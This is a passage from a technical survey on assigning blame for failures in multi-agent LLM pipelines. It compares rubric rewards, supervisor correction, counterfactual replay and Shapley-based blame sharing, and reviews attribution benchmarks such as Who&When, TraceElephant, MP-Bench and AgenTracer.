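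Rubrics are cheap to apply. In *Autorubric* (2026), judging cost about $12 for a run of 50 training steps. The paper also notes that rubric scores, unlike checks by a program, are "not deterministically verifiable". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining rubric rewards with checkable answers did better than using either alone. Gunjal and colleagues treat a passed test as the simplest rubric, with a single criterion that software can check. Rubrics have also begun to move towards assigning blame. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes SRaR, a method that links rubric items to individual steps of a mathematical argument, although all the steps still come from one model.

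### The methods side by side

| Method | What the model judges | What comes out | Standard | Outside check on the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, first phase | One answer | A critique and a revision | A written principle | None |
| Constitutional AI, second phase | Two answers to a prompt | A preference | A written principle | None |
| RLAIF | Two answers to a prompt | A preference | A general idea of quality | None |
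| Rubric rewards | One answer | A score | A checklist for the prompt | Usually none |
| Supervisor correction | A run by several agents | A named agent and advice | A passed test | Tests of the repaired program |

The last column concerns individual judgments during training. In both older projects, people also tested the finished models, which can reveal a problem but happens too late to keep a particular bad label out of the data. The tests in MapCoder-Lite can keep out a bad repair, but they don't show whether the supervisor blamed the right agent.

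We can compare how the methods would handle the first coin failure from earlier, in which the coder correctly implemented a plan to keep taking the largest coin that fits.

To use Constitutional AI's first phase, a developer would need a suitable principle, perhaps an instruction to look for inputs on which the program gives a wrong answer. The model would then criticise the program and rewrite it. If it noticed the flaw, the new program might well be correct, but the coder's input would still contain the old plan, so training on this example would teach the coder to ignore its plan. A rewrite with a new bug would also go into the training data, because the method never runs the program.

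RLAIF needs a second attempt to compare with the first. Suppose this is the other coin failure, with a sound plan but a mistake in the coder's loop. Both programs fail, but the labeler still has to divide its preference between them, say 0.6 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The first program is short and works for most everyday sets of coins, so a labeler that only reads the code could easily prefer it. Training would then favour the unsound plan over the sound one, whose code needed only a small repair. Lee, Phatale and colleagues leave "granular credit assignment" to future work, and a preference between two whole runs doesn't show how much of a failure is due to the planner and how much to the coder.

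A rubric for the coin problem might have three criteria: the method finds the fewest coins for any set of coins (essential, weight 1.0), the program reads the input correctly (important, 0.7), and the code is clear (optional, 0.3). The failed program meets the last two and earns (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. If passing the tests were the only criterion, it would earn 0. A developer may want to give partial credit, but the credit would apply to the run as a whole.

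The supervisor should blame the planner and tell it to work up from the smaller amounts. The new plan and program become training data only if the program passes the tests. The older methods would have produced a revision, a preference or a score from the run whether or not the program passed.

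## What makes one agent responsible for a failure?

In the first coin failure, the planner is clearly to blame, because the coder correctly implemented a bad plan. But in many failed runs several agents make mistakes, so a supervisor needs a rule for choosing which agent to blame. Researchers use two main definitions of responsibility, which can lead to blaming different agents for the same failure.

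### Decisive errors and points of no return

For the Who&When dataset, Zhang and colleagues defined a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest one counts, and the agent that made it is responsible. In symbols:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0; otherwise Δ(*i*, *t*) = 0

responsible agent and step = the pair (*i*, *t*) with Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 and the smallest *t*

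Here *τ* is the trajectory, *i* is an agent and *t* is the step at which it made a mistake. *Z* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. *τ*′ is the same run with a correct action in place of agent *i*'s action at step *t*. Δ(*i*, *t*) is therefore 1 only if the original run failed and the corrected one succeeds.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead looks for the moment when the run was lost:

failure step = the smallest *t* such that every feasible continuation after step *t* fails

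The responsible agent is the one that acted at the step after which the run could no longer recover. In the paper's example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should catch such errors lets it through. The verifier gets the blame because the run could still have recovered until then.

To see how the definitions can give different answers, suppose we add a reviewer to the coin pipeline. The reviewer must test each plan on a small example before the coder sees it. The coder always follows an approved plan, and the system submits only one program.

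| Step | Agent | Action | Would correcting this step save the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Proposes taking the largest coin that fits | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer objects |
| 2 | Reviewer | Approves the plan | Yes | No |
| 3 | Coder | Implements the plan correctly | There is no mistake to correct | No |

The planner is responsible under Zhang and colleagues' definition because it made the earliest decisive error. It is also responsible under MapCoder-Lite's rule of blaming the earliest stage. But failure became inevitable only when the reviewer approved the plan, so under the other definition the reviewer is responsible.

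The two ideas are easy to confuse. *CORRECT* (2025) describes decisive errors as mistakes that "make successful task completion impossible", but formally defines them by the correction test. The planner's mistake passes that test even though the task could still have succeeded afterwards.

*Failure as a Process* marks the decisive error and the point of no return separately. In its illustration, a coding agent makes the decisive error at step 4 and can no longer recover after step 7. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured a similar gap in 47 failed runs by a single coding agent. They used repeated runs to estimate the agent's chance of success after each step. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the step where that chance fell most.

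A model that assigns blame also needs to be told which definition of responsibility to use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), some runs failed because the agent never took a necessary action, and the labels marked the step where it gave up. Judge models tended to pick a much earlier step. When the prompt explained this labeling convention, one judge's average answer on a set of airline tasks moved from 28 to 73 percent of the way through the run, and its accuracy roughly doubled.

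### What happens after a correction?

The correction test depends on what the other agents do next. Zhang and colleagues keep the earlier steps unchanged and assume the later ones are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this assumption makes the test far too easy to pass. Suppose the planner misspells a word in a sound plan, and the coder then makes a fatal mistake in the loop. If we fix the spelling and make every later action correct, the program passes, so the misspelling would be the earliest decisive error.

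Zhang and colleagues can't have intended this, since they say some mistakes don't cause failure. They also told annotators to choose the agent that made "the most serious mistake", which may not be the earliest. The labels in Who&When may therefore follow a somewhat different rule from the formula.

*HPFA* (2026) has a stricter version, in which the system regenerates all the later steps after the correction. The result can then depend on luck, because the coder might avoid the loop mistake on its second attempt and make the spelling correction look important. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) deals with this by choosing the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the outcome, whereas Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

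Inevitability is also hard to apply literally. Language models' outputs vary between attempts, so a coding agent might occasionally ignore a flawed plan that had been approved and write a sound program. If such possibilities counted, failure would often become inevitable only at the very end, and the last agent to act would get the blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* avoids this by considering which agent was responsible for catching the error, although its formula doesn't mention roles. Shen and colleagues instead place the point of no return where they can be confident that the chance of success has fallen below 15 percent and stays there.

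### Three hard cases

A run can contain two errors that both need correcting. Suppose the planner proposes the greedy method, and the coder would misread the number of coins as the amount to pay under any plan. If we correct one error and let the other agent carry on as before, the run still fails, so neither error is decisive. If we instead assume that all later actions become correct, the planner takes all the blame, and the coder gets no correction for a mistake it will make again.

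Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, search for the smallest sets of changes that make a failed run succeed. They tested this on 24 arithmetic tasks, with a planner, two solvers and an agent that combined the solvers' results. In eight of the tasks, they corrupted both solvers' messages so that both needed repair. Testing one message at a time did not find the right repair in any of these eight, nor did a model that only read the log. Testing pairs as well found it in all eight, but the researchers had supplied the correct messages, which a supervisor would have to write itself.

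**A later agent that could have rescued the run.** A strong coder may notice that a plan is unsound and use a better method. Whether the plan is fatal then depends on which model plays the coder. Shen and colleagues' approach can express this, because it divides blame according to how much each step reduced the chance of success. If *V* is the chance of success after a given step, then

share of step *t* = (*V* after step *t* − 1 − *V* after step *t*) / *V* at the start

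Suppose the pipeline has an 80 percent chance of success at the start, 30 percent after the bad plan, and none after the coder implements it. The planner caused 50 of the 80 points lost, so it gets 62.5 percent of the blame, and the coder gets 37.5 percent. With a weaker coder that never departs from the plan it is given, the chance would fall to zero as soon as the planner finished, and the planner would get all the blame for the same plan.

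Often no single step deserves most of the blame. In 30 of the 47 failed runs, the largest drop accounted for less than half of the total loss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also includes a category for runs that fail without a single decisive mistake.

A failure can arise in the hand-over between agents. In one run from Who&When, the Orchestrator, which directs the other agents, told the WebSurfer to click on a control that didn't exist. The WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that blaming either agent alone would be inappropriate.

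Reviewers checked 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. Five of the 14 runs had coordination problems of this kind. In nine, the system had restarted with a new plan at least once, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

### Sharing the blame

If several agents contributed to a failure, we can divide the blame among them, usually with the Shapley value from game theory. We imagine correcting the agents one after another, in every possible order, and record how much each correction improves the chance of success. An agent's share of the blame is the average improvement from correcting it, taken over all the orders.

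With two agents, there are only two orders. Let *v* be the chance of success after correcting the agents in brackets. The planner's share is

½ × [*v*(planner) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ × [*v*(both) − *v*(coder)]

In the run with the greedy plan and the reading mistake, only correcting both agents helps, so *v*(both) is 1 and the other values are 0. The planner's share is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, and the coder's is also ½.

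In the run with the reviewer, correcting either the planner or the reviewer is enough. The planner's share is now ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½, and the reviewer gets the other half. Both runs split the blame equally, but a developer has to correct only one agent in this run and two in the other. Li and colleagues had this problem when they used the two highest Shapley values to choose repairs. The method found every pair that needed joint repair, but it also returned a pair when one change would have been enough.

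Even so, the Shapley value improves on testing each agent separately, which would assign no blame to anyone in the first run and full blame to two agents in the second. Shah checked the Shapley value on a simulated run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Those steps received estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about zero. The shares add up to about 0.91 because the run would still fail 9 percent of the time if both steps were decided again.

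A division of blame that looks fair can still create poor incentives. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) shows that Shapley values don't always encourage agents to perform better, and that a related measure, the Banzhaf index, can assign too much blame.

### Who caused it, and whose change would fix it?

A developer making training data needs to know which agent to change, and this may not be the agent that caused the failure.

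*Locating Hidden Failures* counts a decision as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time. Suppose a search agent passes on a false figure from a website it has good reason to trust, and the task fails as a result. The agent caused the failure but made no error by this standard. The developer could still prevent similar failures by training a later agent to look for a second source.

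In other cases, the agent that failed can't improve through training. In the DoVer study, Ma and colleagues found that the WebSurfer had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page, so better instructions from the Orchestrator didn't help. After they added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, changes to the Orchestrator's messages could repair three previously unresolved runs.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, try to combine cause and repair in one score. They multiply an agent's Shapley value, which they treat as its importance to the system, by the improvement in a simulation where only that agent performs normally. The score favours important agents whose correction would help. But in the run that needs two corrections, correcting either agent alone improves nothing, so both would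 score zero.

A correction that fixes one run may teach an agent behaviour that is wrong in other runs, such as teaching the coder to ignore its plan. For training, the best agent to change is one whose new behaviour would also be right in later runs.

### MP-Bench: several defensible answers

In and colleagues argue that searching for a single culprit is a mistake. They built MP-Bench from the 289 runs described earlier, for which three experts recorded every step they considered faulty. In these runs, agents attempted general assistant tasks, many of which required web research. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, produced 169 of the runs, and automatically assembled teams produced the other 120.

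In and colleagues give the example of a task where one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The first analyst would mark the decision to write code as a mistake, and the second would blame something later. Such differences may help explain why all three experts agreed on so few of the steps that any of them marked.

The benchmark keeps these disagreements by ranking steps according to how many experts marked them. It compares this ranking with one from a model that has analysed the run three times, using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives the most credit for putting widely marked steps near the top. The simpler version of nDCG divides each step's number of expert votes by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the best possible total.

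Suppose three experts marked step 1, two marked step 3 and one marked step 2. A model that ranks them 3, 1, 2 scores

(2/1 + 3/1.58 + 1/2) / (3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2) = 0.92

A benchmark that accepted only step 1 would mark the model's first choice wrong. The results below use this version of the measure and count only each model's top five steps.

| Model | Hand-designed team | Automatically assembled teams |
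|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Most models did much better than chance, but o3-mini did slightly worse than chance on the automatically assembled teams. Combining one answer from each of three different models generally worked better than asking one model three times. GPT-5.1 graded the models' explanations against the experts' and gave them average scores between 6.1 and 8.3 out of 10. Other judges gave different scores but ranked the models similarly.

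Models get near-random results at finding the faulty step in Who&When, which In and colleagues attribute to the benchmark accepting only one answer rather than to a lack of ability. This is probably part of the explanation. In the DoVer review, GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53 percent of the runs with clear labels but only 7 percent of those with uncertain ones, though runs that are hard to label may simply be harder to diagnose.

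But MP-Bench can't show how much of the difference is due to the single answer, because it also uses different runs, mostly newer models and a more forgiving measure. Its task is also easier, since neither the experts nor the models had to decide which error was decisive. The experts judged whether each action was incorrect, and the models listed every error. A strict expert and a lenient one could mark very different numbers of steps and still agree on the main cause.

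Some disagreement also comes from missing information. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers can't reliably assign blame in at least 21 percent of the Who&When runs, because the logs omit what each agent was shown. When its own experts had full logs and an explicit definition, their initial agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is encouraging for training, where choosing the right agent matters more to a developer than choosing the exact step.

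Even when several answers are defensible, a training pipeline has to choose which agents to correct, because each correction trains a particular agent. A ranked list of possible mistakes is therefore only a starting point. But the developer doesn't need to settle who was really to blame. If the supervisor can't decide between the planner and the reviewer, the system can test each correction in a separate re-run, and if both re-runs pass, both corrections can become training examples. With the greedy plan and the reading mistake, separate re-runs would both fail because each fixes only one of the two mistakes, so the supervisor has to recognise that two agents need correcting at once.

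## How often do models blame the right agent?

In the first large test, in 2025, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in about half of the failed runs but rarely found the exact step. The best models of late 2026 name the right agent in about two thirds of short runs. On long runs they have named the right agent in as many as 82 percent, but that test had only 28 runs. They find the exact step in about half of short runs and roughly a third of long ones.

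### GPT-4o on Who&When

Who&When contains 126 failed runs by teams of agents that a program assembled for the task, and 58 by the hand-designed system Magentic-One. The logs average about 10 model calls in the first group and 29 in the second. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o which agent was to blame.

The simplest method is to give the model the task and the whole log at once. It replies with the agent and step it blames, and a reason.

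In the step-by-step method, the model receives the log one step at a time and decides whether the newest step contains the decisive error. The search ends at the first yes, so the model judges each step without access to the later ones.

With binary search, the model reads the log and decides which half contains the error. It repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions.

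The table shows how often GPT-4o was right, in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the model had access to the correct answer to the task for the first figure but not for the second.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Whole log | 54 / 51 | 13 / 14 | 55 / 53 | 5 / 4 |
| Step by step | 35 / 26 | 26 / 15 | 34 / 33 | 7 / 9 |
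| Binary search | 44 / 30 | 24 / 17 | 52 / 36 | 7 / 7 |

Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the agent but the worst for finding the step. On short logs it did worse than random choice at finding the step, though this depends on how one calculates chance. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts random guessing at 12 percent on the same 126 logs, an estimate that better fits the logs' length. By that estimate, GPT-4o did about as well as chance.

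The step-by-step method was much worse at naming the agent. Without access to the correct answer, it scored 26 percent on short logs, slightly below random choice. One likely reason is that the search can stop at a harmless early slip, before the model reaches the real mistake.

Knowing the correct answer to the task helped the model most when it searched the log in stages. On short logs, binary search identified the right agent 44 percent of the time with the answer and 30 percent without it, while the accuracy of reading the whole log fell by only three points without the answer. The supervisor in MapCoder-Lite is closer to having the answer, because a failed sample test shows what the program should have printed.

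Accuracy also fell as logs got longer, and it fell faster for steps than for agents. Zhang and colleagues combined two methods by having GPT-4o name an agent from the whole log and then check only that agent's steps one by one. On the long logs, this hybrid found the right step in about 12 percent of cases, but it used about 149,000 tokens per log, compared with 17,000 for a single reading. The methods were still not accurate enough for practical use with the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

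Totals over many runs were more reliable than single verdicts. Suppose, for example, that the planner caused 60 of 100 failures and the coder caused the other 40. If the supervisor blames the coder for 20 of the planner's failures and the planner for 20 of the coder's, its totals are correct even though 40 of its verdicts are wrong. A developer could still use those totals to decide which agent to work on first, but a training pipeline that relied on the verdicts would send 40 corrections to the wrong agent.

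### What the logs leave out

The Who&When logs omit what each agent was shown, so a reader can't always tell whether a planner that failed to use a fact had ever received it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* presents TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes this information. Software between the agents and their models copies every request and reply, so the record contains each agent's instructions and the messages it saw. The benchmark also describes how each system is built.

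TraceElephant has 220 failed runs. Magentic-One produced 91, and Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85. The other 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate agents here. Its labels mark the point of no return rather than the earliest decisive error, so scores on TraceElephant are not strictly comparable with those on Who&When.

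Besides the three methods above, the researchers let GPT-4o look up the input and output of any step in the record before answering. In another version, the model chose up to three suspected mistakes this way. The system then replayed the run with an instruction to avoid a suspected mistake and examined the next three steps.

| Method | Agent, outcome known | Step, outcome known | Agent, outcome hidden | Step, outcome hidden |
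|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 62.2% | 28.1% | 58.0% | 22.7% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% | 54.0% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% | 37.4% | 9.1% |
| Browsing | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Browsing and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

Removing the agents' inputs and the system description lowered the browsing method's accuracy from 66 to 54 percent for agents and from 30 to 17 percent for steps. The paper's headline improvement of 76 percent is the relative gain from 17 to 30 percent. A single reading of the reduced log scored 51 percent for agents and 16 percent for steps, close to GPT-4o's results on the short logs in Who&When. The weak results in the earlier test were therefore probably due in part to the logs rather than the model.

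Even so, 66 percent is a modest result, because agents that browse the web or edit code caused about half of the failures in each system. In Magentic-One, a rule that always blamed the web-browsing agent would be right roughly half the time without reading anything. Given the task's correct answer and the full record, GPT-4o blamed the right agent in 58 to 68 percent of the Magentic-One runs, or 38 percent with binary search.

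The model also had particular trouble with early mistakes. In Magentic-One it found the labelled step in 52 percent of cases when that step was in the last third of the run, 19 percent in the middle third, and 8 percent in the first. A bad plan can look reasonable until something fails much later. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In a run from Who&When, an agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover, and those attempts look more like errors than the click does.

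A supervisor with this bias blames the agent whose output shows the error, so in training it will tend to correct the coder when it should correct the planner.

Results for the same model can vary a lot between studies. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues gave GPT-4o whole Magentic-One logs from TraceElephant without the answers, it found the right step in 6 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent in the original study. Part of the gap may come from their using only half of the runs for testing, and much of the rest from details such as how they formatted or shortened the logs. A better procedure can also raise accuracy with the same model. ErrorProbe, which uses an analyser and a verifier, raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 15 to 39 percent on their short Who&When logs and from 7 to 22 percent on the long ones.

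### Newer models

On the 126 short logs, step accuracy has roughly tripled since GPT-4o. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave eleven models the whole log, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 45 percent, but its lead over the next three models was too small to be sure of. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45 and 50 percent in repeated runs. Asking the question another way rarely improved accuracy.

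In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on both kinds of log. Their percentages correspond to 63 short logs and 28 long ones.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
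| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Best score by any of seven small open models | 41% | 22% | 61% | 11% |

There are only 28 long logs, so each one changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 23 of them (82 percent), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 64 to 92 percent. The large models found the right step in 25 to 39 percent of the long logs, and the small ones in at most 11 percent. Zheng and colleagues describe the large models as only modestly better on long logs, but this difference seems large enough to matter when choosing a supervisor.

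No model is likely to reach 100 percent, since the experts were unsure of many of their own labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) re-examined 95 published failures of multi-agent systems, using AI tools for part of the annotation. It found that faults often entered the run before the step that people had labelled decisive. A model that named the earlier fault would be marked wrong, even though its answer was defensible.

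But newer models also struggle on other data. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 270 failed runs by agents that operate computer screens or act in simulated physical environments. They scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, with partial credit for naming a nearby step. GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools for looking up records and images, scored 39 for locating the original error and 76 for citing evidence.

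In the same runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of how an error spread scored 85 out of 100 for how well the record supported their links, but only 15 out of 100 for how well their events matched the annotators' reconstruction. The 85 may be somewhat high because GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the grading. A developer who checks only whether a supervisor's reasons sound plausible could accept many wrong verdicts.

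### Planted errors and easy clues

Labels are expensive, so some benchmarks use planted errors. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) has 12,326 failed runs made this way. The software replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then makes an agent commit an error, so the faulty step is known in advance.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text-based game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the planted error in 56 to 59 percent of them. A simple classifier that counted words and looked at only one step at a time found it in all 311. The classifier couldn't compare steps, so it couldn't have noticed, for example, that an agent declares a book ready to be placed when an earlier step says the book isn't there. The planted errors must therefore have been recognisable from their wording alone.

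The three language models don't seem to have relied on such clues. Rewording the faulty step hardly changed the accuracy of the two models that Xu and Gao tested this way. Another clue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning, GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. The models' scores probably reflect some real diagnosis, but the benchmark can't measure how good that diagnosis is, because a word counter gets 100 percent on it.

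Natural failures are harder for the word counter. On 55 of them from the AFTraj benchmark, a similar classifier was right in 20 percent of cases, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each right in 55 percent. The models saw these runs one turn at a time and had to flag the failure at the correct turn.

Xu and Gao also looked at Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents may be at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent, and blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set of agents in 21 percent of cases, compared with 1.5 percent for blaming every agent. The exact-match measure is more useful for a pipeline like MapCoder-Lite, whose supervisor may name several agents, because a supervisor that blames all of them always includes the agents at fault but also orders changes to work that was already sound.

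### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng and colleagues suspected that models may recognise the faulty step without naming it. As a model reads a log, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers took the list, *x*, that the model had computed at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise the lists that belonged to labelled errors. The probe gives each step a score

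*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The step with the highest score is the prediction. The language model itself doesn't change.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best of three prompting methods found the right step in 14 percent of the short logs and 7 percent of the long ones, while the probe found it in 48 and 29 percent. All seven small models showed this gap, which Zheng and colleagues call "knows-but-won't-say".

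The name may be an overstatement. The probes were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark, unlike the prompted models, so they could pick up what labelled steps typically look like. Xu and Gao's word counter did this on planted errors without understanding anything. The failures in Who&When are natural, so their wording is less revealing, but a word counter trained on the same runs would have been a useful comparison. The probe also worked nearly as well on a model with half a billion weights, at 37 and 25 percent, which is suspicious. Because these models read from left to right, the numbers for a step can't reflect anything later in the run.

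Zheng and colleagues then tried to get the information into the models' answers with a method they call grafting. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that each draw on selected parts of the text. The researchers used labelled runs to pick up to five heads that tended to focus on the faulty step, and up to five others that contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. On a new log, without needing labels, the method chooses a step by a vote among the first group and pushes the second group towards writing that step's number.

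Every model found the right step more often with grafting than with any of the three prompting methods, on both kinds of log. Grafting doubled Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at finding the step on short logs, to 30 percent. The results for finding the right agent, which matters more for training, were mixed. On long logs, Qwen2.5-7B found the right agent in 64 percent of cases when prompted to name the agent first and then the step, but in 32 percent with grafting.

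A developer who already has a frontier model gains little from either method for now. When asked directly, the large models in the table above did about as well as the probes on small models, or better. Both methods also need access to a model's internal workings, which outside developers don't have for closed models such as Claude and GPT. Someone who uses an open model as supervisor could try either method, but Zheng and colleagues tested no model with more than 7 billion weights.

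### Would a short pipeline be easier?

MapCoder-Lite's supervisor has a narrower job than the models in these evaluations. It chooses among three agents, each of which produces one output before the code is first tested, so naming the agent at fault also identifies the step. Identifying the step was by far the harder task in Who&When.

The record is also short. MapCoder averages about 2,000 tokens per call, so a pass through three agents should take several thousand tokens. The supervisor sees the problem, each agent's output and the test log, while Who&When leaves out much of what its agents read. The supervisor can also check a suspicious plan by working through a small example, such as paying 6 in the coin task, whereas to check a web search it might have to visit the same pages.

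But a coding pipeline has fewer obvious warning signs. A browser shows an error when a page doesn't exist, but an unsound plan can read as well as a sound one, and the supervisor may have to solve the problem to tell them apart. Mistakes by the retrieval and planning agents also come early, and GPT-4o was worst at tracing early mistakes in Magentic-One.

None of the benchmarks above includes a short, fixed pipeline like MapCoder-Lite's, so their scores are only a rough guide to how often DeepSeek-V3 blamed the right agent there. The closest data are the 44 SWE-Agent runs in TraceElephant. When GPT-4o's input showed that the tests had failed, it named the right module in 64 percent of these runs and the right step in 30 percent after a single reading. Its scores for the other two systems were about the same, so coding by itself doesn't seem to make blame easier to assign. But SWE-Agent's runs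 are long sequences of searching, editing and testing, so they don't show how much a short pipeline would help.

A developer could measure how often a supervisor blames the right agent with fairly little work. One way is to take runs that passed, put a mistake into one agent's output, rerun the later agents, and ask the supervisor which agent caused the new failures. Planted mistakes can be easier to recognise than natural ones, so the test should also include ordinary failures that people have labelled. With 100 runs and a true accuracy of about 80 percent, the margin of error would be roughly 8 points either way.

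That score would also need a suitable baseline. Choosing one of the three agents at random would be right a third of the time, but if the planner causes 60 percent of the failures, always blaming the planner would be right 60 percent of the time.

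## Can re-running or special training improve attribution?

A supervisor that only reads a log has to guess what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. If the system can restart from the middle of a run, a developer can find out through counterfactual replay, which means changing one step of a recorded run, keeping everything before it, and re-running everything after it. In the first coin failure, we would replace the greedy plan with a sound one, have the coder write a new program, and run the tests.

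Fault injection, the source of the planted errors discussed above, starts instead with a run that passed. We put a mistake into one agent's output and re-run the rest. If the run now fails, we already know which agent was at fault.

Both procedures produce labels without human annotators, and researchers have used them to train models that assign blame. In 2025, a small model trained this way matched or beat much larger ones on most measures, but the best general models of 2026 do at least as well without special training. Re-running is more useful for checking individual verdicts, if developers repeat it often enough to rule out luck.

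### AgenTracer

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used both procedures to label more than 2,000 runs from six multi-agent systems working on code, mathematics and general assistant tasks.

For each failed run, DeepSeek-R1 received the log, any error messages and the right answer to the task. It wrote a small correction to the first step, and the system re-ran everything after that step. If the run still failed, DeepSeek-R1 moved to the next step. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled the decisive error, in line with the definition in Who&When. For successful runs, DeepSeek-R1 corrupted randomly chosen steps, one at a time, until the run failed.

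The search through failed runs probably places some labels too early. DeepSeek-R1 was supposed to fix only the local error, but it had the answer, so its correction could also help later agents. In the second coin failure, for example, the plan is sound but the coder makes a mistake in the loop. If DeepSeek-R1 added a warning about the loop to the plan, that could make the run succeed, and the planner would get the blame.

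The search also stops after a single success, which may be luck. Suppose a run has a 10 percent chance of succeeding after a change to a step that didn't cause the failure. If five such steps come before the real mistake, the search will stop at one of them 41 percent of the time.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the labels to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, by GRPO. The model reads a log, names an agent and a step, and receives

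reward = *F* × [0.5 × *A* + 0.5 × exp(−(predicted step − labelled step)² / 2)]

*F* is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise, and *A* is 1 if the answer names the right agent and 0 otherwise. A fully correct answer scores 1. An answer with the right agent but a neighbouring step scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.61 = 0.80, and one with the wrong agent and a neighbouring step scores 0.30. This partial credit lets the model learn from near misses, which are much more common than exact answers early in training.

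The table shows accuracy on Who&When for models that did not have the right answer to the task.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60% | 6% | 40% | 3% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 30% | 53% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 39% | 50% | 19% |

On long logs, training improved the model's accuracy both at finding the step and at naming the agent. On short logs, it made the model far better at finding the step, but the model named the right agent in only about four more of the 126 runs, so a developer who wants to know which agent to train would have gained little there. Larger models have since matched the trained model, and Claude Opus 5 scores higher at naming the agent on both kinds of log, as reported earlier.

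A specially trained model can also help a larger one by choosing what it reads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a filter on successful runs only. The filter selects the 20 percent of steps that look least normal, and the larger model reads only those steps and their immediate context. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on Who&When from 45 to 63 percent in identifying the agent at fault and from 16 to 30 percent in identifying the step.

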